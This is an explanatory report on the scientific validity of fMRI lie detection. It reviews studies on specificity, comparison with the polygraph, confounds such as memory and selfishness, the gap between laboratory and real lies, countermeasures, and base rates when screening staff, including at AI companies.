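The 71% therefore does not measure how well the scans detect sabotage. The 60% to 70% agrees with the published specificity, since a test that clears 33% of honest people flags the other 67%. The 6% that Laken conceded for the same study, according to *fMRI Lie Detection Validity and Admissibility as Evidence in Court*, does not. The 33% and the 6% can't describe the same people scored in the same way, though both mean that most honest people failed. The published figure leaves out participants who failed the ring-and-watch check, so the 6% may come from a different selection of participants.

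The perfect sensitivity also explains why Laken could report Semrau's final pass as "100% accurate". If no liar ever passes, everyone who passes is honest. But the experiment had too few saboteurs to establish that no liar ever passes. If ten of the participants whose results counted were saboteurs, a test that misses a quarter of all liars would still catch all ten about one time in eighteen.

### fMRI against the polygraph

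A scan with many errors could still be better than the polygraph, which government agencies already use. Langleben and colleagues (2016) compared the two methods on the same 28 people, with an average age of 24. Each volunteer secretly wrote down a number from 3 to 8, then took a polygraph test and an fMRI scan two hours apart. In both tests, volunteers were asked about each number in turn and denied having written it. Some took the polygraph first and others the scan, so that tiredness or practice wouldn't favour either method. The questions also covered 1, 2 and 9, which nobody could have written, so some denials were certainly true.

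Three polygraph examiners, each with at least 20 years of experience, had up to 12 weeks to study the charts and name the hidden numbers. Three neuroscientists who had never worked on deception had up to four hours to study the scans. They received 15 minutes of training and a picture of the brain areas that earlier experiments had linked to lying.

| | Polygraph | fMRI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers by each expert, out of 28 | 19, 20 and 20 | 24, 25 and 24 |
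| At least two of the three experts correct | 20 (71%) | 24 (86%) |
| All three experts correct | 17 (61%) | 23 (82%) |

Both methods did far better than guessing, which would have identified the right number for about one volunteer in six. The fMRI experts were 24% more likely than the polygraph examiners to identify the number, despite their inexperience.

This is the best evidence that a scan can reveal more than a polygraph, but the conditions may have favoured the scan. The volunteers had nothing to fear, and the polygraph measures bodily reactions that fear strengthens. Langleben acknowledged this, but thought real fear might also help fMRI, because fear has its own well-known pattern in the brain and an expert might be able to tell it from lying. No Lie MRI helped fund the study, though according to the paper the funders had no part in conducting or publishing the research.

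The paper also reports a specificity of 97%. Each volunteer had five numbers that he or she could have written but hadn't, and the 97% is the share of these that the experts correctly cleared. Everyone in the experiment lied, so the figure doesn't show how often the scans would clear an honest person. An expert picked one number per person and cleared the rest, so he could be wrong about at most one of the five. Random guessing would have scored 83% by the same measure. If an honest person had joined the experiment with no number in their pocket, the experts would have picked one for that person too.

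The two panels agreed on 17 of the 28 volunteers, and they were right about all 17. Langleben suggested that using both tests might therefore protect innocent people, for instance in death penalty hearings, where courts want very few false accusations. But requiring the panels to agree left the other 11 volunteers without a verdict. If the two methods fail independently, the perfect score is not very surprising, because only about one volunteer in this group would be expected to defeat both, and the panels would then have to choose the same wrong number. Still, the result suggests that the methods make different mistakes. An earlier study that recorded brain activity and sweating at the same time had found no gain from combining them. Langleben thought this might be because the questions came too quickly for the skin to settle between answers.

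### Why activity in an area doesn't prove a lie

An expert who identifies the number in a volunteer's pocket may not have detected a lie, because the volunteer also chose that number, remembers it and expects to see it. Jonathan Hakun and colleagues had three people each pick a number and then watch a series of numbers in the scanner. The chosen number produced extra activity in the prefrontal and parietal areas usually linked to lying, both when they denied having picked it and when they just watched without answering.

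The MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience cites a similar result from Matthias Gamer and colleagues in 2012. Their volunteers memorised a banknote and a playing card, then pressed a button for every picture they were shown. Nobody told a lie, yet the memorised items activated some of the same frontal areas as lies had in earlier studies. Memory, rather than lying, could therefore account for the results of many of those studies.

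Neuroscientists call it reverse inference when someone mistakenly concludes that a person is lying because a certain brain area is active. Experiments in which people are asked to lie may show that lying can activate that area, but other mental processes may activate it too.

A scan's value as evidence of lying depends on how often the brain area is also active during truthful answers. As an invented example, suppose an area is active during 80% of lies and 40% of truthful answers, and half of a person's answers are lies. Out of 200 answers, the area would be active during 80 lies and 40 truthful answers, so two-thirds of the answers given while it was active would be lies. If the questions were upsetting and the area was also active during 80% of truthful answers, its activity would be no evidence of lying, even though it would still be active during 80% of lies.

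Machine learning does not by itself solve this problem. Researchers can train software to distinguish lies from truths by patterns across the whole brain, and they can measure how often it is right. But the software will use any signal that separates the two, including a confound, so researchers cannot tell from a high accuracy rate which signal it used.

### Separating lies from selfishness

Lee and colleagues designed their 2024 experiment to find out how much of a brain-scan lie detector's success came from something other than lying. They scanned 40 people with an average age of 21 and excluded seven who had made almost the same choice every time, leaving 33 for the analysis.

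Each volunteer played a game with another person. On every turn, the volunteer saw two ways of dividing some money. For example, the first option might give the volunteer $10 and the other player $7, and the second might reverse the amounts. The other player chose between the options without seeing them, relying on a message from the volunteer.

In the deception game, volunteers told the other player which option would earn that player more money, and a false message could earn the volunteer more. In the control game, the amounts were the same, but volunteers said only which option they preferred, so they could be just as selfish without saying anything false. The researchers told volunteers that other players followed the advice about 78% of the time.

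Nobody told the volunteers to lie, which makes this a better test than most. They also seem to have cared whether they had to lie, since they recommended the option that favoured themselves 61.9% of the time when it required no lie and 54.6% of the time when it did.

The researchers trained a predictor on the deception-game scans of 32 people, tested it on the remaining person, and repeated this until they had tested everyone. Given two average images of a person's brain, one from when they lied and one from when they told the truth, the predictor correctly identified which was which for 26 of the 33 people (78.8%).

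The predictor did much worse on single answers. The researchers measured how often it gave a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen truth. A perfect predictor would do so 100% of the time and a useless one 50%. This one did so 56.6% of the time.

They then tested the same predictor on scans from the control game. It distinguished selfish choices from generous ones with 69.7% accuracy using average images and 55.4% using single choices. Neither figure differed reliably from its accuracy with lies. When they used it to separate lies from choices that were merely selfish, it did no better than chance. It was apparently detecting mostly something that lying for money and simple selfishness have in common, such as weighing one's own gain or feeling uneasy about breaking a social norm.

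### How dual-goal tuning works

Lee and colleagues tried to remove this shared signal with a method called dual-goal tuning. The predictor is essentially a list of weights, *b*, with one weight for each voxel. To score a scan, the software multiplies the activity in each voxel by its weight and adds up the results. A high total means "lie".

From the control game the researchers calculated a second list, *c*, which records how strongly activity in each voxel goes along with selfish choices. To measure how far the lists overlap, they multiplied the two entries for each voxel and added up the products, written *b·c*. If the total is positive, selfish choices will tend to score as lies even when they are honest. Dual-goal tuning subtracts some of *c* from the predictor:

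*b*′ = *b* − *k* (*b·c* / *c·c*) *c*

The overlap between the new weights and *c* is (1 − *k*) times the old overlap, so setting *k* to 1 eliminates the overlap in the data used for the calculation. In practice, the researchers tuned *k* so that the predictor would do no better than chance at identifying selfish choices by people whose data it had not been trained on.

An example with two voxels shows why this can work. Suppose the predictor's weights *b* are 2 and 1, and selfish choices raise activity equally in both voxels, so *c* is 1 and 1. Then *b·c* is 3 and *c·c* is 2. With *k* set to 1, the formula subtracts 1.5 from each weight, leaving 0.5 and −0.5. The new score depends only on the difference between the two voxels, so an equal rise in both doesn't change it. If lying affects the first voxel more than the second, the predictor can still detect it.

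Deleting every voxel that responds to selfishness would have removed both voxels, along with their information about lying. Lee and colleagues tried deletion and two other corrections on the real scans, and found that each removed the confound but lost more of the predictor's accuracy.

After dual-goal tuning, the predictor's scores had almost no relation to selfish choices in the control game. It ranked a single lie above a single truth 56.0% of the time, only slightly below the 56.6% it achieved before tuning. On the harder test of separating lies from choices that were selfish but not deceptive, it scored 53.3%, and none of the other methods beat chance.

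So the scans did contain a signal that distinguished lying from selfishness, but it was very faint. Given a lie and a merely selfish choice, the corrected predictor would rank the lie higher about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Combining many answers from the same person would probably improve on this, as average images did for the original predictor. But averaging only reduces noise, so if part of the remaining signal comes from another confound, averaging will make that part clearer too.

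Lee and colleagues accept that such confounds may remain, because their method removes only what the two games share. Only the deception game required volunteers to consider whether a message was true, so the corrected predictor may partly detect that consideration.

The correction also changed which parts of the brain seemed to matter. A visual area at the very back of the brain had predicted lies well, but no longer did once the shared signal was removed. The superior frontal gyrus, near the top of the frontal lobe, kept some of its predictive power, and earlier studies had also linked it to lying. This is probably the study's most encouraging result for optimists, since it suggests the older experiments weren't detecting only confounds.

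### What researchers think now

Rustad and Brennen, of the University of Oslo, reviewed two decades of this research in *Castles in the Sky* (2026) and concluded that fMRI "is not suited for use as a lie detector". They doubted that fMRI itself is reliable and that findings about groups could support a judgement about a specific lie by a specific person. They also thought an uncooperative person could beat the scan too easily. Kozel and Langleben did show that a scan can support a correct judgement about an individual, at least when everyone is lying and the only question is which answer is the lie. But a court or an employer would ask whether the person is lying at all, and on that question the sabotage study strongly supports Rustad and Brennen.

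Lies may not share one recognisable pattern of brain activity. *Beyond monetary incentives* (Yin, Chen and Liu, 2026) found that activity during deception depended on the context in two parts of the prefrontal cortex and in the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain. Software trained on one kind of lie might therefore miss another.

The brain activity involved in lying also differs between people. When volunteers in another experiment had a chance to cheat for money, brain areas associated with self-control helped habitual cheaters to be honest and usually honest people to cheat. A detector that treats mental control as a sign of lying could therefore flag habitual cheaters when they told the truth rather than when they lied.

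Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen quote a 2008 description of brain imaging as "the savior of scientifically verifiable lie detection in the courtroom". Supporters now make a more modest case, and parts of it are sound. Kozel's ring-and-watch method worked about as well in a second city as in the first, and fMRI did better than experienced polygraph examiners on the same people. Langleben concluded from his comparison that the method deserved larger trials, with honest participants, realistic rewards and penalties for lying, and software to read the results.

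*Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* suggests that interrogators might use fMRI in special cases, for instance by showing a suspect a picture of the crime scene to see whether he recognises it. This would avoid some of the confounds, because the examiner would want to measure memory. But a suspect may have an innocent reason to know the place.

The trials that Langleben wants would be worth running, if only because so few existing experiments included honest people. Lee and colleagues' control game suggests that the trials should also have some honest participants make selfish choices or recall vivid memories in the scanner, to show how many of them the test wrongly classifies as liars.

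## Do laboratory results hold for real lies?

Nobody has measured how accurate fMRI lie detection is on real lies. In a typical experiment, a researcher asks a healthy student to lie about something that happened earlier the same day, and the student loses at most a small bonus if the scan exposes the lie. A guilty suspect chooses to lie, may have told the same story for years and could go to prison. Researchers have studied some of these differences one at a time, and several appear to change the brain activity the scan records.

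### Lies told on instruction

*Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* (Meier, Ray and colleagues, 2021) pooled 45 fMRI studies of deception. In at least 26 of them, the researchers told volunteers when to lie, and volunteers could choose in only about ten. Someone told to lie doesn't have to decide whether the lie is worth the risk, a decision that presumably takes mental work of its own. According to Langleben and Moriarty, the judge in the Semrau case noted that scans of such people might be detecting obedience to the experimenter rather than lying. In one of Langleben's playing-card experiments, a team member told volunteers to lie, as if without the other researchers' knowledge. This made the lie feel less like part of the task, but the volunteers were still following an instruction.

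When Lee and colleagues let volunteers choose whether to lie, their software ranked a single lie above a single truth only about 57% of the time. Langleben's group had classified 78% of single answers correctly when volunteers lied on instruction. The tasks and accuracy measures differed, so the gap may have little to do with choice. Lee and colleagues also point out that, across many experiments, chosen lies have raised activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex and in the anterior insula, a fold beneath the frontal lobe. Meier and colleagues also linked the insula and frontal areas to lying, using mostly instructed lies, so the two kinds of lie probably have something in common.

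Researchers have a practical reason to keep telling participants when to lie. People who are free to choose tell fewer lies, as *Deceptively simple … The “deception-general” ability* explains, and this leaves less data to analyse and gives the experimenter less control.

### The fear of being caught

Sip, Carmel and colleagues (2013), in *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow*, tested whether it matters if a liar thinks he can be caught. Each volunteer searched two offices, stole earphones or a USB memory stick, and hid the object in a locker. He then met an interrogator, a researcher posing as a polygraph expert, who showed him a smooth trace, said to mean truth, and a spiky one, said to mean lying. The polygraph's electrodes were fake, and a computer had drawn the traces. The researchers never told volunteers to lie, but promised they could keep the stolen object if the interrogator couldn't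 tell whether they had taken anything.

In the scanner, volunteers answered 35 recorded questions about the theft. Fourteen were about the object they had taken, which they would want to lie about, and 21 were about the other object, which they could truthfully deny taking. For half of each session the researchers said that the lie detector was on, and for the other half that it was off. One volunteer confessed within the first few questions and another fell asleep, which left 17 to analyse.

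| Brain area | Volunteers believed the detector was on | Volunteers believed it was off |
|---|---|---|
| Right amygdala, right inferior frontal gyrus, left posterior cingulate cortex | More active during lies | More active during lies |
| Right hippocampus and the tissue around it | More active during lies | No reliable difference |
| Left temporal pole | More active during lies | More active during truths |

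Software trained to treat activity in the left temporal pole as a sign of lying would therefore get its answers backwards for someone who thought nobody could catch him. The areas in the top row are more promising because they distinguished lies from truths whether or not people thought they could be caught.

Both findings need repeating. The groups of voxels were small, at 10 to 26 each, and Sip and colleagues did not correct for the number of voxels they tested. The stakes were also low. Twelve of the 17 volunteers found it easier to lie with the detector off, but some said they would have been more nervous outside an experiment. Every volunteer had stolen something, so the results can't show how fear of the test affects an innocent person's brain.

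*Reputation risk during dishonest social decision-making modulates anterior insular and cingulate cortex* compared lies that could damage the liar's reputation with lies that couldn't. Several brain areas looked most active during the riskier lies, including parts of the prefrontal cortex that earlier studies had linked to lying. The effect was statistically reliable in only one, in the left anterior insula. Still, if a mild social risk can change brain activity, the threat of prison may well change it more. We can't tell from experiments where people risk nothing worse than losing a memory stick whether that change would make lies easier or harder to detect.

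### Practised liars and untypical subjects

If lying shows up in a scan because it takes effort, practice should make it harder to detect. An early experiment described by Meier and colleagues found that well-rehearsed and spontaneous lies both raised activity in the front of the prefrontal cortex and around the hippocampus, so rehearsal doesn't remove every trace. However, *Lie Detection Using fNIRS Monitoring of Inhibition-Related Brain Regions*, which measured blood oxygen with light shone through the scalp, could identify people who lied infrequently but not people who lied often. With only 32 participants, this is weak evidence, though it fits the effort theory. Nobody seems to have scanned people telling a lie they had kept up for years, and Laken knew of no such research when he testified.

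The participants are also unlike many of the people courts or employers would want to test. Those in the light-based study were between 18 and 26, while Semrau was 63 and said he was tired. Age and some medicines affect blood flow, which fMRI measures, so there is a physical reason to expect different results from older or medicated people. Langleben and Moriarty reported that the average differences between lies and truths did not seem to depend on sex, handedness or language, but they listed age, common drugs and cognitive status among the factors researchers still had to test.

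### The ground-truth problem

Scanning real suspects would avoid all these differences, but often only the suspect would know whether he had lied. In experiments, researchers know who lied because, as *Historical Techniques of Lie Detection* points out, they asked for the lies themselves. When a real suspect fails and insists that he told the truth, an examiner with no other evidence can't tell whether he is lying again or the scan made a mistake. The examiner therefore can't count how many of the people who failed should have passed. A theft may leave evidence to check, such as fingerprints or a recovered watch, but a lie about what someone intends to do may leave none.

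When researchers don't tell people what to do, they can't always be sure who cheated. In *Memory-Based Deception Detection*, Geven, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues (2018) offered students extra course credit for answering ten quiz questions correctly. Two questions were so obscure that no more than 6% of people in a pilot study could answer either one, so the researchers assumed that anyone who got both right had looked them up. They dropped another 22 students who got exactly one right from the analysis because they couldn't tell whether these students had cheated, but an investigator can't drop a suspect for that reason.

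### How confessions inflate accuracy

Studies of lie tests in real cases can use confessions to establish who was lying. This makes the test look more accurate than it is, because the test result influences who confesses. Interrogators put pressure on suspects who fail and send home many of those who pass. If a guilty suspect fails and then confesses, the test is counted as correct. If he passes, he has little reason to confess, so the test's mistake is usually left out of the study.

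Studies can also miss mistakes about innocent suspects. A study can confirm that a suspect was innocent if someone else confesses to the crime. But when an innocent suspect fails the test, the police may focus on him and stop looking for the culprit. Nobody else then confesses, so the study doesn't count the mistake.

In an invented example, police test 100 guilty and 100 innocent suspects with a method that is right 60% of the time. Of the 60 guilty suspects who fail, 30 confess under questioning, while only 2 of the 40 who pass ever confess. Someone else's confession later clears 30 of the 60 innocent suspects who pass, but only 4 of the 40 who fail.

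| | Suspects tested | Test was right | Confirmed by a confession | Test was right in confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 100 | 60 | 32 | 30 |
| Innocent | 100 | 60 | 34 | 30 |
| Total | 200 | 120 (60%) | 66 | 60 (91%) |

Researchers who looked only at the confirmed cases would report 91% accuracy for a test that was right 60% of the time. If interrogators questioned only the suspects who failed the test, even a coin toss would appear to catch every liar, because everyone who confessed would already have failed it.

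Researchers can avoid this by keeping the test result from the police and confirming guilt with evidence independent of the test, such as DNA or a video recording. But few cases have such clear evidence, and those that do may not be typical.

### The argument that laboratory results carry over

Ashkenazi, Goldzweig and colleagues (2024), in *Successful use of the forced choice test for detecting concealment*, write that a lie test is unlikely to perform very differently in the field than in the laboratory, or on spontaneous lies than on instructed ones. They cite a single study for this, *Self-initiated versus instructed cheating in the physiological Concealed Information Test* (Geven and colleagues, 2018). In it, 65 of 174 people cheated in a trivia quiz on their own initiative, and another 68 cheated because the researchers asked them to. A concealed information test, using skin conductance,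 heart rate and breathing, worked about equally well on both groups. Because a small study can miss a real difference, the researchers also calculated how strongly the data favoured no difference, and found substantial support for it.

Geven and colleagues' study of course-credit cheats found a similar result using reaction times. Both the 142 students who chose to cheat and the 107 who cheated on instruction were slower to deny the answers they had looked up than other answers. Geven and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a concealed information test detected people who chose to commit a mock crime about as well as people ordered to commit one.

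This is good evidence that one difference, whether a person chose to cheat, matters little in a concealed information test. Such a test checks for recognition, and a student who has looked up an answer will recognise it whoever had the idea of looking it up. It is weaker evidence about fMRI lie detection, which compares lies with truths and so depends on the lying itself. In the reaction-time study, the researchers told everyone to hide what they knew during the test, so the students who chose to cheat did not also choose to lie about it.

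The claim about the field has even less support. The study that Ashkenazi and colleagues cite compared two groups of volunteers in an experiment, so it can't show what happens when a suspect faces prison. In their own test, suspects guess between two answers, and examiners look for people who avoid the right one too often. They tried it on 277 students, whom they told to deny attending their own college. They offered the students a chance to win about $150 and warned them that failure would mean a tedious writing task. They say they know of no field studies of the test and recommend conducting some.

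Carrie Fisher died partway through Geven and colleagues' experiment, which included an obscure quiz question about a book she had written. News reports might have taught innocent students the answer, so the researchers discarded the data of 44 people tested that week. Real investigations would also have this problem, and an examiner on a criminal case might never find out that a detail had leaked.

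Research on eyewitness identification is one encouraging precedent. Langleben and Moriarty point out that critics once made similar complaints about the early experiments in that field, and they say its findings now count as scientifically reliable evidence. Reaching that point took a great deal of further research.

### What a proper trial would need

Langleben and Moriarty wanted to test fMRI lie detection the way developers test a new drug or diagnostic device. That testing has three phases, starting with small studies and ending with large Phase III trials that measure how well the product works on the people who will use it. They thought fMRI lie detection was stuck between Phase I and Phase II.

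Langleben and Moriarty proposed a series of studies at several centres, each with perhaps 30 to 100 participants. Some would keep the lying task the same and vary the people, to find out whether age or medication changed the results. Others would test similar people and vary what they stood to gain or lose by lying. To measure false alarms properly, the researchers would mix a few liars into a much larger number of honest participants. The whole programme would need hundreds of people and cost millions of dollars, though less than an average Phase III drug trial. The pair argued that it would not have to wait until neuroscientists understood how the brain produces a lie, since doctors prescribe antidepressants without knowing exactly how they work.

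Such a trial should probably scan some people twice. Meier and colleagues cite an analysis that put the average test-retest reliability of fMRI tasks at 0.397, on a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent results. If a person's scan changes that much between visits, passing one test may not predict passing the next.

The stakes of a real investigation would be the hardest thing to reproduce in a laboratory. Kraft and Giordano (2017), in *Integrating Brain Science and Law*, note that accuracy rates of 90% or more came from willing and fairly relaxed volunteers, while conditions in a criminal investigation are likely to be very different. Researchers can offer larger rewards, but they can't ethically threaten volunteers with prison. To test the scans under that threat, they would have to scan people in real investigations, keep the results sealed, and wait for independent evidence to show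 who had lied.

Nobody appears to have run the trials that Langleben and Moriarty proposed. The companies selling the scans couldn't afford large trials, and no regulator required them. Congress set aside $5 million in the 2004 and 2005 defence budgets for a deception-detection centre at the University of South Carolina, but in 2012 Langleben and Moriarty could find no peer-reviewed papers on lie detection from it. A $10 million MacArthur Foundation project on law and neuroscience had produced useful basic research but had not measured real-world error rates. Langleben's own comparison with the polygraph, published in 2016, had 28 participants, all of whom lied. In 2024, *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* still found no proven method for judging whether testimony is true.

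## Can people beat the scan?

Volunteers have beaten fMRI tests in experiments, sometimes with only a few minutes' preparation. They used countermeasures, which are things a person does on purpose to change a test's result. People can indirectly change the blood flow in their brains through what they do and think about during the scan. Researchers already knew that physical and mental countermeasures could weaken polygraph tests, but brain scans seemed harder to fool because people can't feel or directly control that blood flow.

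### Three experiments

*Lying in the Scanner* (Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2011) was the first fMRI study of countermeasures. In a concealed information test, Harvard undergraduates saw a series of dates that included their own date of birth and hid that they recognised it. A birthday is so familiar that it should be easy to detect, and activity towards the front of the brain did reveal it in every student. The researchers also taught the students a covert technique for making some of the other dates more noteworthy. When the students used it, accuracy fell from 100% to 33%, and the average difference between honest and deceptive answers across the group disappeared too.

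*Goal-Directed Modulation of Neural Memory Patterns* (Uncapher, Boyd-Meredith and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people could hide a memory from a decoder, software that learns to recognise patterns of brain activity. Twenty-four men aged 18 to 31 studied photographs of 200 faces. About a day later they saw those faces again in the scanner, mixed with 200 new ones. In the first half of the session they said honestly whether they recognised each face, and the researchers used these scans to train the decoder. In the second half they tried to fool it, using instructions they were given only at that point, in the scanner.

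The decoder ranked a remembered face above a new one 67% of the time when the men were honest, but 51% of the time, no better than chance, when they hid their memories. Accuracy on the decoder's most confident tenth of answers fell from 73% to 52%.

The same group had earlier found that a similar decoder, trained on laboratory photographs of faces, could recognise other people's memories of scenes from their own lives. That makes it less likely that this decoder failed simply because the second task differed from the one it had learned. In one analysis, the men even caused the decoder to be wrong slightly more often than it was right. Eight to ten seconds after a face appeared, it ranked the remembered face higher only 43% of the time.

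The men could not completely hide which faces they recognised. Between four and six seconds after a face appeared, the decoder still did a little better than chance, at 55%, and it tended to do best on the men who remembered the faces best. The men apparently had to recognise a face before they could start hiding that they knew it. A culprit may remember a real crime much better than a stranger's photograph, so his memory may be harder to hide.

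Hsu, Begliomini and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of mental countermeasures on neuroimaging-based concealed information tests*, tested a purely mental technique, which is harder to spot than a physical one. Twenty students in Padua watched the digits 3 to 8 appear in the scanner. At first, the digit that would later be secret meant nothing to them. Then they learned which digit it was and hid it from an experimenter who they believed was trying to identify it from their scans. Finally, after practising the technique for 12 trials, they used it to hide the digit again. The technique was meant to make the secret digit less significant and the others more so.

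The researchers measured activity in seven brain areas that had reacted to the birthdays in Ganis's experiment. Using the average across these areas, they ranked a student with a secret above a student without one 86% of the time. The mental technique reduced this to 71%. It reduced the score from 85% to 63% for machine-learning software that used the seven areas separately, but only from 80% to 79% for software that used the whole brain. Hsu and colleagues suggested that whole-brain analysis might therefore resist countermeasures better.

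That result is less reassuring than it looks, because Hsu and colleagues had trained the software on scans of other students using the same technique, which an examiner would seldom have. They also tried training it only on students who were hiding the digit without a technique, which is closer to real use. They then set the threshold so that the software wrongly flagged 20% of students with no secret.

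| What the software used | Secret-keepers flagged, no technique | Secret-keepers flagged, using the technique |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity in each of the seven areas | 80% | 61% |
| Every voxel in the seven areas | 75% | 37% |
| Every voxel in the brain's grey matter | 65% | 42% |

The whole-brain software now missed many more of the students who used the technique. Its overall ranking score fell only from 79% to 73%. That drop was not statistically significant, but an experiment on 20 people can easily miss a real effect.

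### Why countermeasures work

A concealed information test compares a person's reaction to one item with his reactions to others, and he can alter either side of the comparison. In Hsu and colleagues' experiment, average activity in the seven areas was 3.22 (in arbitrary units) for the secret digit and 0.71 for the other digits, a gap of 2.51. When the students used the mental technique, the averages were 2.06 and 0.89, and the gap shrank to 1.17. They had removed more than half of the difference the test relies on, mostly by reacting less to the secret digit.

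The legal and scientific review *Evidence of memory from brain data* also identifies reliance on comparisons within the test as a weakness. An fMRI examiner can't avoid these comparisons by measuring only the reaction to the secret item, because the signal has no fixed zero.

The brain areas used in lie detection also respond to many things other than lying. Earlier experiments had shown that memory or selfishness could look like lying in a scan. This lack of specificity contributes to false alarms, and Hsu and colleagues point out that it also makes a test easier to beat, because a person can change the activity in these areas by thinking about something unrelated to the secret.

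In *Intentional retrieval suppression can conceal guilty knowledge in ERP memory detection tests*, Bergström, Anderson and colleagues (2013) used EEG and found that people could deliberately suppress the brain activity that normally accompanies a memory. Recognition therefore isn't always automatic, although supporters of memory tests had hoped that a suspect who saw a reminder of his crime would react whether he wanted to or not.

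### Would it work without a coach?

None of the three fMRI experiments tested the kind of scan that Cephos sold, which compared lies with truths. That scan is probably vulnerable too, because it also depends on a comparison, but these experiments can't show how vulnerable. Results from 20 or so volunteers also can't show how often a real suspect would beat a scan. The volunteers had help from researchers who knew exactly how the test worked, and most suspects wouldn't.

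Some evidence suggests that wanting to pass isn't enough. Kozel's group offered volunteers money to fool the ring-and-watch test but taught them no technique, and the test still worked on most of them. *Financial Incentive Does Not Affect P300 in the Complex Trial Protocol* similarly reports that money did not change the result of an EEG test.

A recent eye-tracking experiment suggests the opposite. In *Looking to Deceive*, Milosavljević, Panjevac and colleagues (2026) had 25 students steal an envelope of cheques from a professor's office, then told them to avoid detection without explaining how. Another 25 read an article with all the details of the theft but had no reason to hide what they knew, and 25 more knew only that a theft had happened. A camera tracked the students' eyes as they looked at pictures on a screen. Software could distinguish the article's readers from the third group,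 but could not distinguish the thieves from the third group.

A test like this could implicate an honest person who had read about the crime and clear the person who committed it. People can control their gaze much more easily than their blood flow, so the result doesn't show that an uncoached person could beat fMRI. But it is a good reason not to assume that only trained people can beat a recognition test.

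### Tests designed to resist countermeasures

Most work on tests designed to resist countermeasures has used EEG. In the older EEG test, a person had to watch for a target item while the examiner measured his reaction to the secret one. The two items competed for his attention, which weakened the signal and made it easier to disguise. In 2008, Peter Rosenfeld, who also worked on Ganis's experiment, and his colleagues developed the Complex Trial Protocol, which separates the two tasks. According to *The effect of mental countermeasures on a novel brain-based feedback concealed information test*, the protocol has resisted several kinds of countermeasure. But Rosenfeld's group later found that more refined strategies could partly defeat it, as Bowman, Filetti and colleagues (2014) note in *Countering Countermeasures*.

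Bowman's group tried to leave people no time to use a countermeasure. Each volunteer took a false name and watched streams of 15 first names flash past at ten a second. At that speed people consciously notice very few names, but their real name tends to stand out, and the EEG records the brain's response when it does. People would find it hard to fake a similar reaction to another name if they hadn't noticed which other name kept coming up.

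The method identified all 12 volunteers who used no countermeasure. It also identified 27 of the 30 who had received one of three sets of instructions for beating it. To measure false alarms, the researchers tested eight people with their real names left out of the test. Two of the 48 comparisons between names that meant nothing special to these people came out positive.

These are the best results so far for a brain test that people were trying to beat, but only ten volunteers followed each set of instructions, and they had one session to try a strategy the researchers had chosen. A person's own name is also an unusually strong stimulus, and a detail from a crime might not stand out as much. *Breakthrough percepts of familiar faces* (Hajilou and Bowman, 2026) has since extended the method to less striking items. Hajilou and Bowman tested 14 students at the University of Kent and could distinguish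 the faces of lecturers the students knew from those of lecturers at another university. The students didn't know that familiar faces would appear, and nobody asked them to hide anything. Hajilou and Bowman say the face version still needs testing on people who try to beat it.

Hsu and colleagues suggested adapting the countermeasure-resistant EEG formats to fMRI, but the 2026 experiment still used EEG. The blood-oxygen signal that fMRI measures is too slow to separate names shown a tenth of a second apart, so a scanner would probably have to compare whole streams of names.

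### Catching people who try

An examiner who can't prevent countermeasures might still detect them. The technique in Ganis's experiment left traces in the part of the brain that controls movement, so an examiner who knew to look there could have noticed it. Hsu and colleagues chose a mental technique partly to avoid this kind of detection, and concluded that researchers still needed a way to detect such techniques.

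Response times may also reveal countermeasures, because doing something extra during a test takes time. Bowman and colleagues cite research suggesting that response times, together with another feature of the EEG, can expose most people who use countermeasures against the Complex Trial Protocol. Response times were less useful in Padua, where students took an average of 554 milliseconds to answer when they used the mental technique and 538 when they hid the digit without it. The difference wasn't statistically reliable.

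Head movement is the easiest thing to check. It can spoil a scan, so researchers routinely estimate it to correct the images. An examiner would therefore notice someone who kept moving to make the scan unreadable. But honest people fidget too, and this check would miss someone who kept still and changed what he was thinking about. Uncapher's and Hsu's groups both included head movement in their analyses, but neither reported using it to identify countermeasures.

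The brain activity involved in hiding a memory may reveal more than the activity involved in answering honestly. When Uncapher and colleagues trained a new decoder on scans from the second half of the session, it ranked remembered faces above new ones 78% of the time, compared with 67% for the original decoder when the men were honest. The men's techniques had left a clear pattern. But the researchers could train the new decoder only because they knew which faces each man had studied and had told him which techniques to use, and an examiner testing a stranger would not have that information.

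Even a reliable sign of countermeasures wouldn't prove guilt. Honest people also have a reason to use them if they have heard how often a test flags truth-tellers.

### Who would prepare

Laboratory accuracy rates come from people who had little or no time to prepare. In high-stakes testing, the people an examiner most wants to catch have the most reason to prepare, and some have plenty of time and money. A spy might have the help of an intelligence service, and someone who controls a frontier AI company could hire neuroscientists, rent a scanner and practise until he passed. None of the three fMRI experiments gave volunteers that kind of opportunity, yet two of them found large effects after brief instruction or practice on the day.

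Honest employees would mostly arrive unprepared, so they would face the test's ordinary rate of false alarms. The worst offenders would prepare, so the test would catch them less often than the published sensitivity suggests, which also makes a pass less reassuring. An examiner could make preparation harder by keeping the format secret. But rival companies or governments would have little reason to trust a test they couldn't inspect, and inspecting it would give them the information they needed to train their people to beat it.

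Any trial meant to support high-stakes use should therefore include liars who know the test format, have practised in a scanner for months and will earn a large reward if they pass. Computer security firms similarly test their defences by paying skilled people to break in.

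## What happens when a lie test screens for rare wrongdoers?

When an employer gives a lie test to a large staff and only a handful have done anything wrong, most of the people who fail will be innocent. This would happen even if the test were much better than the polygraph or any existing brain scan, and even if nobody prepared for the test. Testing people with no particular offence to investigate is called screening. American security agencies have screened their staff by polygraph for decades, and their record is the closest precedent for testing the staff of an AI company.

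### The arithmetic of rare offenders

An employer looking at a failed test wants to know how likely it is that this person is guilty. Let *s* be the test's sensitivity (the share of guilty people it flags), *c* its specificity (the share of innocent people it clears) and *p* the base rate. Then:

Chance that a flagged person is guilty = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

Chance that a cleared person is innocent = *c*(1 − *p*) / (*c*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *s*)*p*)

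In the first formula, *sp* is the share of the whole staff who are guilty and fail, and (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*) is the share who are innocent and fail. If *p* is very small, most people who fail will be innocent unless the test almost never fails an innocent person.

Statisticians call the two results the positive and negative predictive values. Langleben and Moriarty argue that courts should count them as part of a lie test's error rate. They also expected that most of the government workers flagged by polygraph screening would be innocent, and that the screening would miss a substantial share of the liars.

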